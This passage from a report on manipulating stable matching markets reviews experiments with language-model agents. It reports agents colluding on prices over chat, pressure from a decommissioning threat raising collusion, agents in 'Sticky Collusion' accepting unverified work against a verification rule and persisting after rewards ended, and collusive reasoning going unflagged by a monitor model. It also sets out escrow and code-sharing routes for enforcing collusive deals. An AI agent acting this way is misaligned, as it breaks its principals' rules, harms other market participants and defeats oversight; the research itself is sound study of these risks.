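| A chosen matching is the only stable one | Hard | Hard |

Arranging a whole matching is easier than arranging a single pair. When the briber buys whole preference lists, anyone who takes a bribe can put their intended partner first, and then they block nothing. The briber therefore needs to bribe at least one member of every pair that would block the chosen matching, and in a two-sided market there are fast methods for finding the smallest such group. *Manipulating the outcome of stable matching and roommates problems* (2022) shows that making a chosen matching stable is still solvable when participants have several places and each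 charges a different price.

Deferred acceptance always picks the stable matching that is best for the proposers, so making a matching stable doesn't guarantee that the procedure will produce it. Only the third goal guarantees that outcome, and it is computationally hard to achieve. Boehmer and colleagues describe their hardness results as a shield against manipulation, but one that protects only in the worst case and only against the cheapest attack. A briber who can afford to spend more may not need to find the cheapest attack. If the briber can buy both a proposer and a receiver, they only need to rank each other first, because they would then block any matching that kept them apart.

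A price per swap is also a poor guide to how much an accomplice would lose by submitting a false list. Nurse n1 moved a ward up two places and lost nothing. If doctor d1 makes a single swap, of h1 and h2, then h1 gets d2 and d1 loses its first choice. An accomplice who can predict the outcome would charge for losing its partner and for the risk, however many names it moved.

A payment from a receiver to a proposer can also be legitimate. If h1 offers d2 a bonus for working there, and d2 then truly prefers h1, the hospital has raised its wage and d2's list is no longer false. If h1 instead paid d1 to rank h2 first, it would be buying a false list from a doctor it did not intend to hire.

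### The types of coalition so far

The table compares the outcome of each type with the outcome of honest lists. Each receiver has one place unless stated otherwise. "A reward" means that the liar keeps the same partner and so has no reason of its own to take part, although a small favour might be enough to persuade it.

| Who lies | Who gains | Who loses | Is payment needed? | Is the outcome stable for the true preferences? |
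|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receivers who shorten their lists to their best stable partners | The liars, and sometimes other receivers | Proposers | No | Yes |
| Receivers who must list everybody | Some of the liars, and sometimes other receivers | Proposers | Perhaps, to settle which liars gain | It can be |
| A receiver with several places | The liar, and sometimes other receivers | Proposers | No | Not always |
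| A receiver who takes a worse partner to help another receiver | The other receiver | The liar and some proposers | Yes | No |
| A proposer who keeps the same partner and helps other proposers | Other proposers | Some receivers | A reward | No |
| A proposer who takes a worse partner to help another proposer | The other proposer | The liar and some receivers | Yes | No |
| A proposer who keeps the same partner and helps a receiver | That receiver, and sometimes others | Other proposers | A reward | Yes, if the liar only moves receivers up |
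| A proposer who takes a worse partner to help a receiver | That receiver | The liar, and often others on both sides | Yes | Not always |
| A proposer who keeps the same partner, together with the receiver it helps | That receiver | Other proposers | A reward | Not always |
| A receiver who helps a proposer | That proposer | The liar and some other proposers | Yes | No |
| Nobody, but a receiver with several places signs a proposer early | The receiver, and sometimes the proposer it signs | Other proposers | Not always | No, in both examples above |

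## Checking how AI agents report their preferences

Theorems establish which false preference lists could help, but only experiments can show whether AI agents submit them. In two experiments from 2026, language models submitted lists to deferred acceptance on behalf of people, and most of the lists were truthful. But the models represented only proposers, and a proposer acting alone cannot gain by lying.

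### Proposers under deferred acceptance

Hoshino and colleagues set up markets with five proposers and five receivers, each looking for one partner. They used five sets of preferences and described each market in three ways: as job seekers and companies, as students and high schools, and as parents and nursery schools. The agents ran on either GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off, or Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave 30 settings, and they ran each procedure 100 times in each one.

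Each agent's prompt contained that agent's true preferences, everyone else's, and the rules of the procedure. Hoshino and colleagues gave the agents this information because it makes lying easiest. Each proposer's agent then submitted one list, and a computer carried out the rest of the procedure.

In every setting, deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86 percent of trials. Hoshino and colleagues compared this with free negotiation, in which agents on both sides exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds. A match became final as soon as a receiver accepted an application. When the computer paired agents at random for each conversation, at most 60 percent of the matchings in any setting were stable. When proposers chose whom to approach, usually less than 70 percent were stable, although 99 or 100 percent were in three settings.

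Two of the markets came from an experiment that Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten ran with people. Under deferred acceptance, the agents in these markets submitted exactly their true preference list about 95 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for people.

At that rate, if the agents' mistakes were independent, all five would report truthfully in about 77 percent of trials. Stable matchings occurred more often than that, which means many of the false lists did not prevent one.

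The share of people who report their preferences truthfully varies widely between experiments. Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026), in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, recruited 324 parents and 216 students. Participants competed in groups of 18 for places at seven schools and earned £55 for getting their first choice. Under deferred acceptance, 26 percent of the parents and 22 percent of the students ranked the schools truthfully. Earlier experiments had found rates from 16 percent to above 90 percent. Freer and colleagues also report an overall rate of 44 percent for the experiment by Cerrone and colleagues, which is lower than the figure used in the comparison with AI agents.

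Few of these false lists came from a complete failure to understand the rules, since 88 percent of participants passed a comprehension quiz. Participants who scored higher on a reasoning test were less likely to be truthful. None of the lies helped the liar under deferred acceptance, and most did not change the liar's school.

Hoshino and colleagues found that some agents named the procedure or its dominant strategy in their written reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither. These agents may have been recalling a famous theorem from their training data, an advantage that most people lack. Agents were truthful less often under top trading cycles, a procedure in which proposers in effect trade their priority at one receiver for a place at another. Truthful reporting is also a dominant strategy there, but Gemini's agents reported truthfully only about 70 to 90 percent of the time.

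GPT-5.2 also submitted more false lists when the proposers were described as job seekers than when they were described as students or parents, although the description did not affect what an agent could gain. Across both models and all procedures, including those that reward lying, the average truth-telling rate was 58 percent in the job market and 62 percent in each of the other two markets. Hoshino and colleagues did not establish why. The effect is small, but the residency match is a job market, so truth-telling rates from school choice may be slightly too high for it.

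### Procedures that reward lying

The same agents often lied under the Boston procedure, which many school districts once used. It resembles deferred acceptance except that every acceptance is final, so a student rejected by a popular first choice may find their second choice already full.

Gale's market of three students shows why making acceptances final rewards lying. Student B prefers V to U and U to W. If everyone is honest, V and U permanently accept C and A in the first round, respectively, so B ends up at W. If B lists U first instead, U accepts B over A. Under deferred acceptance, B could try V first and still get U.

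Hoshino and colleagues found that agents who lied under the Boston procedure often got a partner they preferred to the one they would have had if everyone had been honest. Some of that gain may have come from other agents' lies, because the comparison changes every agent's list at once. Even so, habit does not explain the agents' truthful reports, since they were much less truthful when the rules rewarded lying, with the same kind of prompt and the same goal.

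A third procedure, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, rewards lying only occasionally. It runs deferred acceptance, then looks for proposers who took a receiver from another proposer and later lost that receiver. It removes the receiver from the proposer's list and runs deferred acceptance again. In Gale's market, C takes V from B and then loses V to A. Removing V from C's list helps A and B in the same way as C voluntarily stepping aside did.

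Under this procedure, agents were truthful about 87 percent of the time in the two markets from the human experiment, compared with about 70 percent for people. When the agents lied, they often ended up worse off. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the agents had misunderstood the rules or overthought them. At least with these two models, the agents could therefore find a simple profitable lie but were poor at finding a subtle one.

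The example prompt that Hoshino and colleagues print for deferred acceptance contains the rules of the efficiency-adjusted version. This is probably a printing error, because the agents were significantly more truthful under deferred acceptance in nearly every setting. If they had received the same prompt for both procedures, they should have been equally truthful under both.

### How prompts change the lists

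In *Engineering Simplicity*, published in September 2026, Kehang Zhu, Anand Shah and David Parkes looked more closely at mistakes. Their markets had four students and four schools with one place each. Each agent knew its own student's preferences, the student's priority at each school, and which schools were generally popular, but not the other students' preferences. They aimed to run 50 markets for each model and prompt.

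The error rate was the share of pairs of schools that an agent put in the wrong order. With the standard description of deferred acceptance, it was 1.0 percent for GPT-4o, 2.6 percent for Gemma 3 27B, 5.8 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 7.6 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an average of 4.2 percent. A list of four schools contains six pairs, so the average is about one wrong pair for every four lists, and at least about three quarters of the lists had no errors.

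Zhu and colleagues then changed the explanation or instructions in the prompt while leaving the procedure alone.

| Change to the prompt | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2% |
| States that a rejection only sends the student on to the next school | 0.2% |
| Sets out what follows from acceptance or rejection at each choice | 1.7% |
| Asks the agent to plan for one rejection | 7.8% |
| Asks the agent to plan for two rejections | 5.1% |
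| Asks what the other students will do | 5.1% |
| Asks what the other students expect this student to do | 9.1% |
| Tells the agent to be averse to risk | about 18.8% |

Telling the agents that rejections are safe almost eliminated the errors, leaving about one wrong pair in every 80 lists. A later section considers wording like this as a remedy.

Asking the models to plan ahead made some of them less accurate. Planning for one rejection raised GPT-4o's error rate from 1.0 to 4.8 percent and Gemma's from 2.6 to 12.7 percent, while Claude's and Gemini's changed little. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these prompts gave the models something to strategise about without helping them see that no strategy was needed. Questions about other people's beliefs had a similar effect on some models. When the prompt asked what others expected of the model, Gemma's error rate rose to 14.3 percent, but Gemini's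 fell slightly.

None of these false lists could have helped the student whose agent submitted them. An operator who found many false lists from proposers would therefore need other evidence before suspecting collusion. The result for risk aversion also suggests that a principal who asks an agent to be cautious could cause false reports by accident.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a version that replaces the full list with a series of questions, such as whether a particular school is the student's favourite among those left. A yes answer settles the match immediately. Gemini made no errors in 179 decisions, GPT-4o made none in 188, Gemma made 3 in 210, and Claude made 16 in 194. These are counts of wrong answers rather than wrongly ordered pairs, so they do not show whether the questions worked better than full lists.

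### What stronger models can do

Zhu and colleagues chose older models that still made enough mistakes to study. They also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only as bidders in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy in these auctions. Values ranged from $0 to $49. Under the standard rules, the stronger models' bids differed from the true value by 3 cents on average, compared with about $3.20 for the older models.

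Stronger models could still fail badly when the rules were reworded. One version told bidders that the highest bid by anyone else would set their "price to win". Claude Sonnet 5 had been bidding its exact value, but with this wording its average error rose to $8.70. In many cases it mistook the auction for one where winners pay their own bid, and correctly worked out how to bid in that auction. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected.

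If something similar happened in a matching market, many copies of one model might misread the rules in the same way and submit similarly false preference lists without any agreement between them. But these were auction bids, so they do not show how often stronger models submit false preference lists.

To collude in matching, agents also have to predict how a false list would change everyone's match. In 2025, language models were poor at the calculations this requires. Hosseini, Khanna and Singh (2025), in *Matching Markets Meet LLMs*, gave seven models complete preference lists for markets with 10, 20 or 50 participants on each side and asked for a stable matching. Models with reasoning training did well on the smallest markets, but with 50 participants on each side and random preferences, only Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, in 8 percent of cases.

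Explaining the procedure in the prompt made little difference because the models already knew the steps. They made small errors reading the lists, which accumulated over a long run. The models were also bad at checking matchings and often reported blocking pairs that did not exist.

*Reasoning with Preference Constraints* (Fauchard, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested models with publicly available weights on 369 college admissions problems with 5 to 20 students. The models had to stay within each college's number of places, produce a stable matching, and give each student the best college they could get in any stable matching. QwQ and GPT-oss, which had reasoning training, far outperformed the others, but no model met all the requirements consistently. Telling a model what was wrong with its answer sometimes helped at first, but later attempts could be worse.

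These failures offer little protection against collusion today, because newer models have surpassed the ones tested and both benchmarks required the models to work out the matching in text. An agent that can run code could carry out deferred acceptance exactly with a short program. Fauchard and colleagues included such a program in one of their prompts, but the model could only read it. An agent that had everyone's preference lists could use the same program to test one false list after another.

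### Lies that no agent had the chance to tell

In both 2026 experiments, the computer used the receivers' true rankings, so no agent could submit a false list for a receiver. One of the markets that Hoshino and colleagues used shows how much the experiments miss by excluding false lists for receivers.

| Job seeker | True preferences | Company | True preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| j1 | k4, k1, k2, k5, k3 | k1 | j5, j3, j4, j1, j2 |
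| j2 | k5, k1, k2, k4, k3 | k2 | j4, j1, j2, j3, j5 |
| j3 | k4, k3, k5, k1, k2 | k3 | j4, j5, j1, j2, j3 |
| j4 | k4, k2, k3, k1, k5 | k4 | j2, j4, j5, j3, j1 |
| j5 | k4, k5, k3, k2, k1 | k5 | j1, j4, j5, j2, j3 |

With honest lists, deferred acceptance matches each job seeker with the company of the same number. Company k3 gets j3, its last choice.

Now suppose k3 lists only j4 and j5. It rejects j3. Then k5 also rejects j3, who next displaces j1 from k1. Job seeker j1 displaces j2 from k2, j2 displaces j4 from k4, and j4 displaces j1 from k2. Then j1 displaces j5 from k5, and j5 applies to k3.

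| Company | Partner with honest lists | Partner after k3 lies |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | j1, fourth choice | j3, second choice |
| k2 | j2, third choice | j4, first choice |
| k3 | j3, fifth choice | j5, second choice |
| k4 | j4, second choice | j2, first choice |
| k5 | j5, third choice | j1, first choice |

All five companies gain and all five job seekers lose. An agent for k3 would have needed only everyone's preferences to find this lie, and the proposers' prompts contained them. Agents' behaviour under the Boston procedure gives some reason to think an agent for k3 might have told it. But truncating a list takes more foresight than moving a less popular choice to the top, and the agents did badly at finding the subtler lies that can help under the efficiency-adjusted procedure. The experiment therefore does not settle whether receivers' agents would lie.

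Receivers could sometimes have gained by truncating their lists in the markets used by Zhu and colleagues too. School x ranked student B first and A second, while school y ranked A first and B second. If A ranked x first and y second, and B ranked y first and x second, their preferences conflicted in the same way as those of d1, d2, h1 and h2, and either school could have gained by truncating its list. But the schools' priorities were fixed, and no agents acted for them.

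The students in these markets could not have gained as a group without payments, even if their agents had been able to talk. A and B held the top two places in every school's ranking. If they had different favourites, both got them. If they had the same favourite, one got it and had no reason to swap, and the other got their second choice. C and D divided the last two schools in the same way. No exchange would have benefited everyone in it, so the experiment could not have revealed this kind of collusion.

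In two of the markets used by Hoshino and colleagues, such exchanges could have helped some proposers without making any other proposer worse off, as in Gale's example. The resulting matching is always unstable, and at least 86 percent of the matchings were stable, so the agents rarely if ever helped one another in this way. That is unsurprising, because an accomplice would have gained nothing by helping. Each agent had instructions to get the best partner it could for itself, and it submitted its list without communicating with the others, so it could not ask for a favour or offer to pay for one.

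During free negotiation, agents could talk only to those on the other side of the market, so two job seekers could not agree to avoid competing for the same jobs. Nobody could offer money. The agents also did not submit preference lists, so their conversations could not lead to false ones. The results show how well the agents bargained without a clearinghouse, but not what they would have agreed to before entering one.

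As of June 2026, Hoshino and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic study of language-model agents in matching markets. Their experiment and the one by Zhu and colleagues both used existing models without training them on the results of earlier matches. A hospital's agent that took part every year might learn which lies had worked, even if it never saw the other participants' lists. Repeated contact would also give agents a chance to return favours and punish broken promises, which matters in the experiments on collusion in pricing and auctions in the next section.

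## Judging whether AI agents can make a collusive deal and keep it

In the two matching experiments from 2026, agents submitted their lists without talking to one another. Evidence on whether agents would make collusive deals therefore comes from other settings, mostly simulated markets where they set prices or quantities.

### The steps of a deal

A deal to submit false lists takes up to seven steps. The table shows why each one is hard for people and what changes when AI agents do it.

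| Step | What is hard for people | What AI agents change |
|---|---|---|
| Find partners | The few people whose lists matter are usually strangers | Agents can contact thousands of participants cheaply if they have a channel |
| Reveal true preferences | Others may lie or misuse what they learn | Agents exchange lists faster but have the same reasons to lie |
| Compute the joint lie | The effect of a false list depends on a long chain of offers | An agent that can run code can test many lists |
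| Agree on shares | Haggling takes time, and everyone wants more | Haggling is cheap, but bluffing can still prevent a deal |
| Submit the lists | Nobody can check a confidential list | Agents could show one another their instructions |
| See the result | People learn who got whom, but not who lied | Very little |
| Pay or punish | Promises may be worthless after the match, and many people never meet again | Agents can use automatic payments and remember past partners |

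Agents help colluders most with the computation. With a thousand participants on each side, deferred acceptance takes at most a million offers, so an ordinary computer can try thousands of false preference lists in minutes.

Agreeing on shares is harder because it depends on what people are willing to reveal. In the priced version of Gale's market, student C's help was worth 40 to student B and cost C nothing. If both know this, B can offer a small payment and C will take it. Otherwise, C can claim to be giving up a good chance at university V, and B can claim not to care much about V. *Bargaining Mechanisms for One-Way Games* (2015) describes the same problem between a polluter and a victim. A victim who knows the polluter's costs can work out the smallest payment that will stop the pollution. When costs are private, a theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite implies that the two may fail to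 reach a deal that would benefit both. An AI agent that bargains hard for its principal has the same reasons to bluff as a person does.

Revealing a doctor's true list is also risky. If her agent tells other agents that she would accept her fifth choice, they might be able to sell that information to a hospital, because hospitals need doctors' true lists to know where to truncate their own.

### Collusion through a chat channel

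Language models sometimes try to fix prices without being told to. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated metals market in which the five buyers and five sellers were all language models. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, which made the competitive price $90. In each of 30 rounds, the agents submitted bids and asking prices, and a trade took place when a bid met or exceeded an asking price. In ten sessions, each seller could also message all the other sellers once per round, while in another ten, sellers could not communicate. The prompts told agents to maximise profit and did not suggest collusion.

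Sellers running on GPT-4.1 planned more coordination when they could send messages, and their asking prices rose above $90 and moved closer together. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, while average total profit was $451 with messages and $613 without, though the confidence intervals overlap for both measures. The higher price and lower profit suggest that the sellers lost trades by asking for too much. They could find partners and agree on a plan, but the plan did not clearly raise their profit. In a match, an accomplice could lose their place if the plan was bad.

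Pressure from the principal had a larger effect than the chat channel. Agrawal and colleagues gave some sellers a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission agents that did not maintain healthy profit margins, and the average price rose to $96.26. Other sellers received a warning that an overseer was reading their messages and that colluders would lose their licences, and the average price fell to $86.24. With both the threat and the warning, it was $96.16, so the warning made almost no difference to sellers under pressure. A hospital that demanded top candidates by any means might also push its agent toward collusion, though this experiment did not test that.

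### What weakens collusion

Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that simple pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error can collude without exchanging messages, and Fish and colleagues later found the same for language models that set prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that such studies mostly used identical or nearly identical agents, and they test what happens when agents differ.

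In most of Keppo and colleagues' experiments, copies of a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters set prices for up to 1,000 rounds. The agents could see past prices and their own sales, but could not talk to each other. The researchers prompted patient agents to value next round's profit at 95 percent of this round's, and impatient agents to care only about the current round. They ran each condition ten times.

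| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents, only one of which sees the other's past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents running on models of different sizes | 21% |
| One patient agent and a trial-and-error algorithm | 2%, or 8% if the algorithm keeps learning |
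| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results for larger groups probably understate how far prices were above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Under their demand formula, the competitive price falls as sellers join, to about $1.31 for five if nothing else changes. The five sellers' prices were about 15 percent above that, although the sellers never settled on a stable price.

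Applicants often enter a match only once, so they have no future cooperation to lose by breaking a deal. Preference lists are also often confidential, which makes it hard to see whether a partner kept a promise.

### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Agents that have started to collude may continue after the reason for it has gone. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) paired agents that checked each other's work on short pieces of code. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing a complete log, but the logs were always too long for the messages. Agents earned a reward for judging the work correctly, so they usually earned more by accepting it from a summary. Once both agents had accepted each other's work in two episodes, Cahyono treated collusion as established, saved the history, and restarted it under different conditions. The study used 15 such histories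 from each of three models.

After a notice that rewards had stopped, both agents still accepted unverified work in 56 percent of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 97 percent with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 100 percent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, and the colluding pairs stopped colluding after Cahyono erased both agents' memories.

Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh one. If the reward had stopped, the newcomer always followed the rule, so the pair no longer colluded. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56 to 99 percent of its decisions, depending on the model. If the reward continued, collusion often returned. With GPT-6-Luna, it returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were fresh. When the newcomer ran on a different model, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs.

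This matters for matching because hospitals return every year while most applicants do not. A hospital's agent that remembered earlier deals would keep meeting new applicants' agents, and might draw them into deals as long as the deals were beneficial. But the agents in Cahyono's experiment were breaking a rule that made it impossible to accept even good work, which may explain their willingness to break it. When Cahyono allowed complete logs through, colluding agents rejected nearly all the faulty work planted in the test. Cahyono also tried two simulated markets, but could not measure persistence because even fresh agents did not start out competing.

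### Instructions that forbid collusion

A ban in the prompt can stop collusion, have little effect or make prices worse for buyers, depending on the model.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two firms decide how much of two goods to produce. The firms could collude by each specializing in one good. Without any rule, 50 percent of 90 runs ended in severe collusion, meaning that the firms divided the market far more than competing firms would. A written ban reduced this only to 44.4 percent, and GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with the ban than without it. In a third version, a program monitored production and fined suspected colluders 35 to 100 percent of a round's profits, and severe collusion fell to 5.6 percent.

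Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested a small DeepSeek model in a pricing game with two sellers. The competitive price was $1.47, and the price that maximised the sellers' joint profit was $1.93. Agents told only to maximise profit charged $1.67 on average, while those also told to avoid collusion charged $1.90 and earned less. Riemer and colleagues conclude that the extra instruction made the agents less rational. GPT-5.4 responded better to such prompts.

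Keppo and colleagues found the opposite problem with GPT-5-mini. A ban lowered the average price charged by two patient sellers from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above their cost of $1 and 29 percent below the competitive price.

An agent's written reasoning may not show whether it obeyed a ban on collusion. Riemer and colleagues altered the DeepSeek model's internal activity in ways that moved its prices from almost competitive to strongly collusive. A language model that read the reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 percent across that range of prices.

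### How far this carries over to a yearly match

A price cartel lasts only if its members fear punishment. In the model that Keppo and colleagues use, let $\pi^c$ be a seller's profit per round when both keep to the high price, $\pi^d$ the profit in a round when that seller alone undercuts, and $\pi^*$ the profit when they compete. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the other seller detects the undercutting, after which they compete for ever. A seller's discount factor is the value it puts on next round's profit as a share of this round's. The cartel lasts only if each seller's discount factor is at least

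$$\bar\delta = \frac{\pi^d-\pi^c}{\pi^d-\pi^c+\rho\,(\pi^c-\pi^*)}.$$

For example, suppose a seller earns 10 by competing, 15 by colluding and 20 by undercutting. For the deal to hold, the discount factor must be at least 0.5 if the other seller always notices the undercutting, and at least about 0.91 if the other seller notices one time in ten. Someone who enters a match only once has a discount factor of zero, so no threat about later rounds will stop them from breaking a deal with their partners.

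But some matching deals do not need a threat. A price cartel is fragile because each member can gain by undercutting the others. By contrast, if receivers with one place each all truncate their lists at their best stable partners, none of them can gain by changing its list. The two universities that had to submit complete lists could each gain by lying only if the other was honest. If they took turns lying, the one whose turn it was to be honest would lose by lying too. The conditions that break up price cartels would therefore not necessarily prevent deals among receivers.

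They matter more when an accomplice needs a reward. Suppose one hospital gives up something to help another, which promises to return a favour worth $b$ at the first opportunity. If an opportunity arises each year with probability $r$, and the first hospital's discount factor is $\delta$, the promise is worth

$$\frac{r\delta}{1-\delta(1-r)}\,b.$$

With a discount factor of 0.95 and an opportunity every year, the promise is worth 95 percent of $b$. If $r$ is 1 percent, about the highest share of residency programmes that could gain by truncating in Roth and Peranson's data, the promise is worth 16 percent of $b$. The returned favour would then have to be worth more than six times what the hospital gave up to do the first one, even if the hospital was certain to receive it when the chance came.

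Most applicants cannot trade favours across years. But a company that supplies their agents returns every year, and could in principle ask this year's clients to help each other in exchange for help that earlier clients gave. A client who made a sacrifice would get nothing back, so the company would probably have to pay them or hide what it was doing.

### Payments that depend on the match

Agents can enforce a collusive deal without repeated punishment by making a payment depend on the final match. In escrow, a third party holds money and releases it when an agreed condition is met. A smart contract is a program on a shared digital ledger that can do this automatically.

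In Gale's market, B could put 10 into escrow before anyone submits a list, with the money going to C if B gets V and back to B otherwise. C could then not collect the money after submitting a true list, because B would end up at U, and B could not refuse to pay after getting V. If the escrow held the money until B had started at V, it would also protect B against a new arrangement between C and V after the match.

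AI agents already have access to payment tools of this sort. In *SoK*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems and standards for trade between agents. None fully ensured that agents would accept only work that met the agreed requirements, and an escrow can work as designed and still pay for bad work. A match result is easier to check than the quality of work, but B could save 10 by denying that it got V, so the escrow would need the result from a source other than B. Getting the result is easy if the operator publishes it and harder if the operator sends it privately.

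Even with escrow, B may pay for a place that B would have got anyway, and C may lose W. A payment that depends on another student's match would also leave a record that investigators could use as evidence, and courts might not enforce the agreement if the escrow failed.

Even perfectly enforceable payments do not always lead a group to its best joint outcome. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, studied games in which players first make binding offers to pay one another for particular actions and then choose what to do. They found that the outcome can be inefficient even when everyone knows all the payoffs, contracts cost nothing, and a court can see what each player did. The published version (2005) reports the same main result.

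In one of Jackson and Wilkie's examples, two people, here called Ann and Bob, can each pay 5 towards something that benefits both. The first contribution is worth 4 to each of them, and the second is worth another 3.

| | Bob contributes | Bob does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ann contributes | Ann 2, Bob 2 | Ann −1, Bob 4 |
| Ann does not | Ann 4, Bob −1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |

Without payments, neither contributes. If each promises the other 2 for contributing, neither can gain by refusing to contribute, and both can end up with 2. But Ann can do better with different promises. She can commit to not contributing by promising Bob a large sum if she does, and she can promise him slightly more than 1 if he contributes alone. Bob then contributes, and Ann ends up with almost 3. Bob could try the same thing. Because each wants to use payments to get the better deal, they may miss the outcome that is best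 for them jointly. Jackson and Wilkie find that this is less of a problem with three or more players.

Binding payments can also make honest reporting unstable. *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013) summarises a result by Jackson and Wilkie for two players. An equilibrium of the original game survives only if it gives each player at least as much as that player could secure if they alone could offer payments. If A and the universities are honest, Gale's market becomes a game between B and C. Honest lists are worth 60 to B, but B could get almost 100 by paying C a small amount to list W first, so honest reporting would not survive if B could make that offer binding.

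Jackson and Wilkie assume a court that can see every action, but the preference lists submitted in a match are usually confidential. A contract can then depend only on who is matched with whom, unless the agents can prove what they submitted.

### Agents that can read one another's instructions

Agents might prove what they will submit by showing one another their code or instructions. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains, Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs that can read each other's code can cooperate fully even if they meet only once. In early versions of this idea, each program cooperated only with an exact copy of itself, so even a harmless change to the code would prevent cooperation.

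*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs that tried to analyse unfamiliar code did badly. The three highest-scoring programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models may be better at analysing code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that they could write programs that read an opponent's code and adapted to it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* notes that their behaviour was sometimes cooperative and sometimes deceptive.

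Glass used strategies written in words instead of code. Each of nine strategies had a turn to share a sum of money with each of the others or keep it all. A language model read both strategies and decided which choice was implied by the one whose turn it was. A strategy of sharing only with those that would share back scored highest, and one of always keeping the money scored lowest. Cooperating cost little in this game, since receiving a share was worth about five times what it cost to give one. An accomplice in a match who keeps the same partner also gives up little by cooperating.

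Even readable instructions may not determine what agents will do. Suppose C's agent will list W first if B's agent will pay, and B's agent will pay if C's agent will list W first. Both instructions are consistent with making the deal and with not making it. Glass points out the same ambiguity for two strategies that each share only if the other would.

Another problem in a real match is that the instructions shown to others may not be the ones that produce the list. In Glass's tournament, the language model applied the same text that the other strategies could read. In a match, a student could show others a cooperative agent, then log in before the deadline and change the list by hand. Agents would need proof of the final submission, which the operator might refuse to provide.

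### Coordination through a shared provider

Many hospitals might also truncate their lists without any deal because they all use the same AI model and get similar advice. They would then skip most of the steps in the table, since they would not need to find one another, agree on shares or pay anyone. None of these experiments tested whether this happens in a match.

However, good advice differs between hospitals. Suppose a provider tells all three hospitals in the small market to list only their first choice, and h3's first choice is d1. Hospitals h1 and h2 get their first choices, but h3 stays empty and d3 has no post. In a market where about 1 percent of hospitals could gain by truncating, telling every hospital to truncate heavily would hurt many more than it helped.

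A provider that held its clients' preference lists could give each hospital different advice. If it served both sides, it could also find accomplices. In the example with nurses and hospital wards, it would see that nurse n1 could help ward w1, but only by harming n2 and n3. If n2 and n3 were also clients, the provider would be using its position against them.

It is unclear whether agents running on the same model are more likely to coordinate. Cahyono cites work by Aharon and colleagues in which models that could not communicate made the same choice more often if they came from the same family. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no sign that firms using the same model colluded more. On their scale from 0 to 4, collusion without any rule averaged 2.98 for same-model pairs and 3.22 for mixed pairs. In the auctions run by Agrawal and colleagues, groups that mixed GPT-4.1 and Claude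 sellers charged less on average than all-GPT-4.1 groups but had a slightly higher total profit, with overlapping confidence intervals. These results give little reason to think that using several providers would prevent collusion, although any one provider would then find it harder to collect enough lists.

### Why collusion could be feasible and still rare

At most about one residency programme in a hundred could gain by truncating its list, so a hospital director would have little reason to plan a conspiracy. But a provider with enough lists could check every client each year and recommend a false list only where it would work, which could lead to several false lists every year. Groups of proposers might have further opportunities that Roth and Peranson did not count.

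But the provider would need the lists of nearly everyone in the relevant chains, and applicants have good reason to keep their lists from hospitals. Small markets do not necessarily offer more to gain, as the match for thoracic surgeons showed. A company with thousands of clients would also risk losing many of them if it helped a few hospitals.

Deals that need an accomplice can fail in more ways, because the accomplice must trust the prediction and someone must pay. They are most plausible among a few participants who know one another's preferences and can see the result. In a large match, truncation by receivers is the greater risk, but only if one company or group holds most of the lists. Truncation needs neither payment nor punishment.

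## Instructing an agent that acts for a participant

A participant who uses an agent in a match has to decide what it may put on the preference list, whom it may contact and what it may promise. The developer has to decide what the agent should refuse to do. Both sets of decisions depend largely on which side of the market the participant is on.

### Agents for proposers

A proposer's agent acting alone should submit the true list, since no other list can get its principal a better partner. A doctor can simply tell her agent to rank the hospitals in the order she wants them, however slim her chances at the top ones. Telling the agent to be cautious or to think about rivals may do harm, because such prompts made some models submit false lists more often.

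If a pupil likes thirty schools but may list only twelve, she has to choose which to leave out, and the best choice depends on her chances at each. Her agent should still rank the twelve in her true order of preference, because no other ordering of the same twelve can get her a better place.

The main risk is that the agent misreads what its principal wants. Some mistakes are harmless, because a doctor gets whichever hospital on her menu ranks highest on the submitted list. In the three-doctor market, d3's agent could swap h1 and h2 without changing anything, since neither is on d3's menu. If d1's agent made the same swap, d1 would lose her first choice. Mistakes about where the list should end can be worse. Leaving out an acceptable hospital may leave the doctor without a post, and including one she would refuse may commit her to working there.

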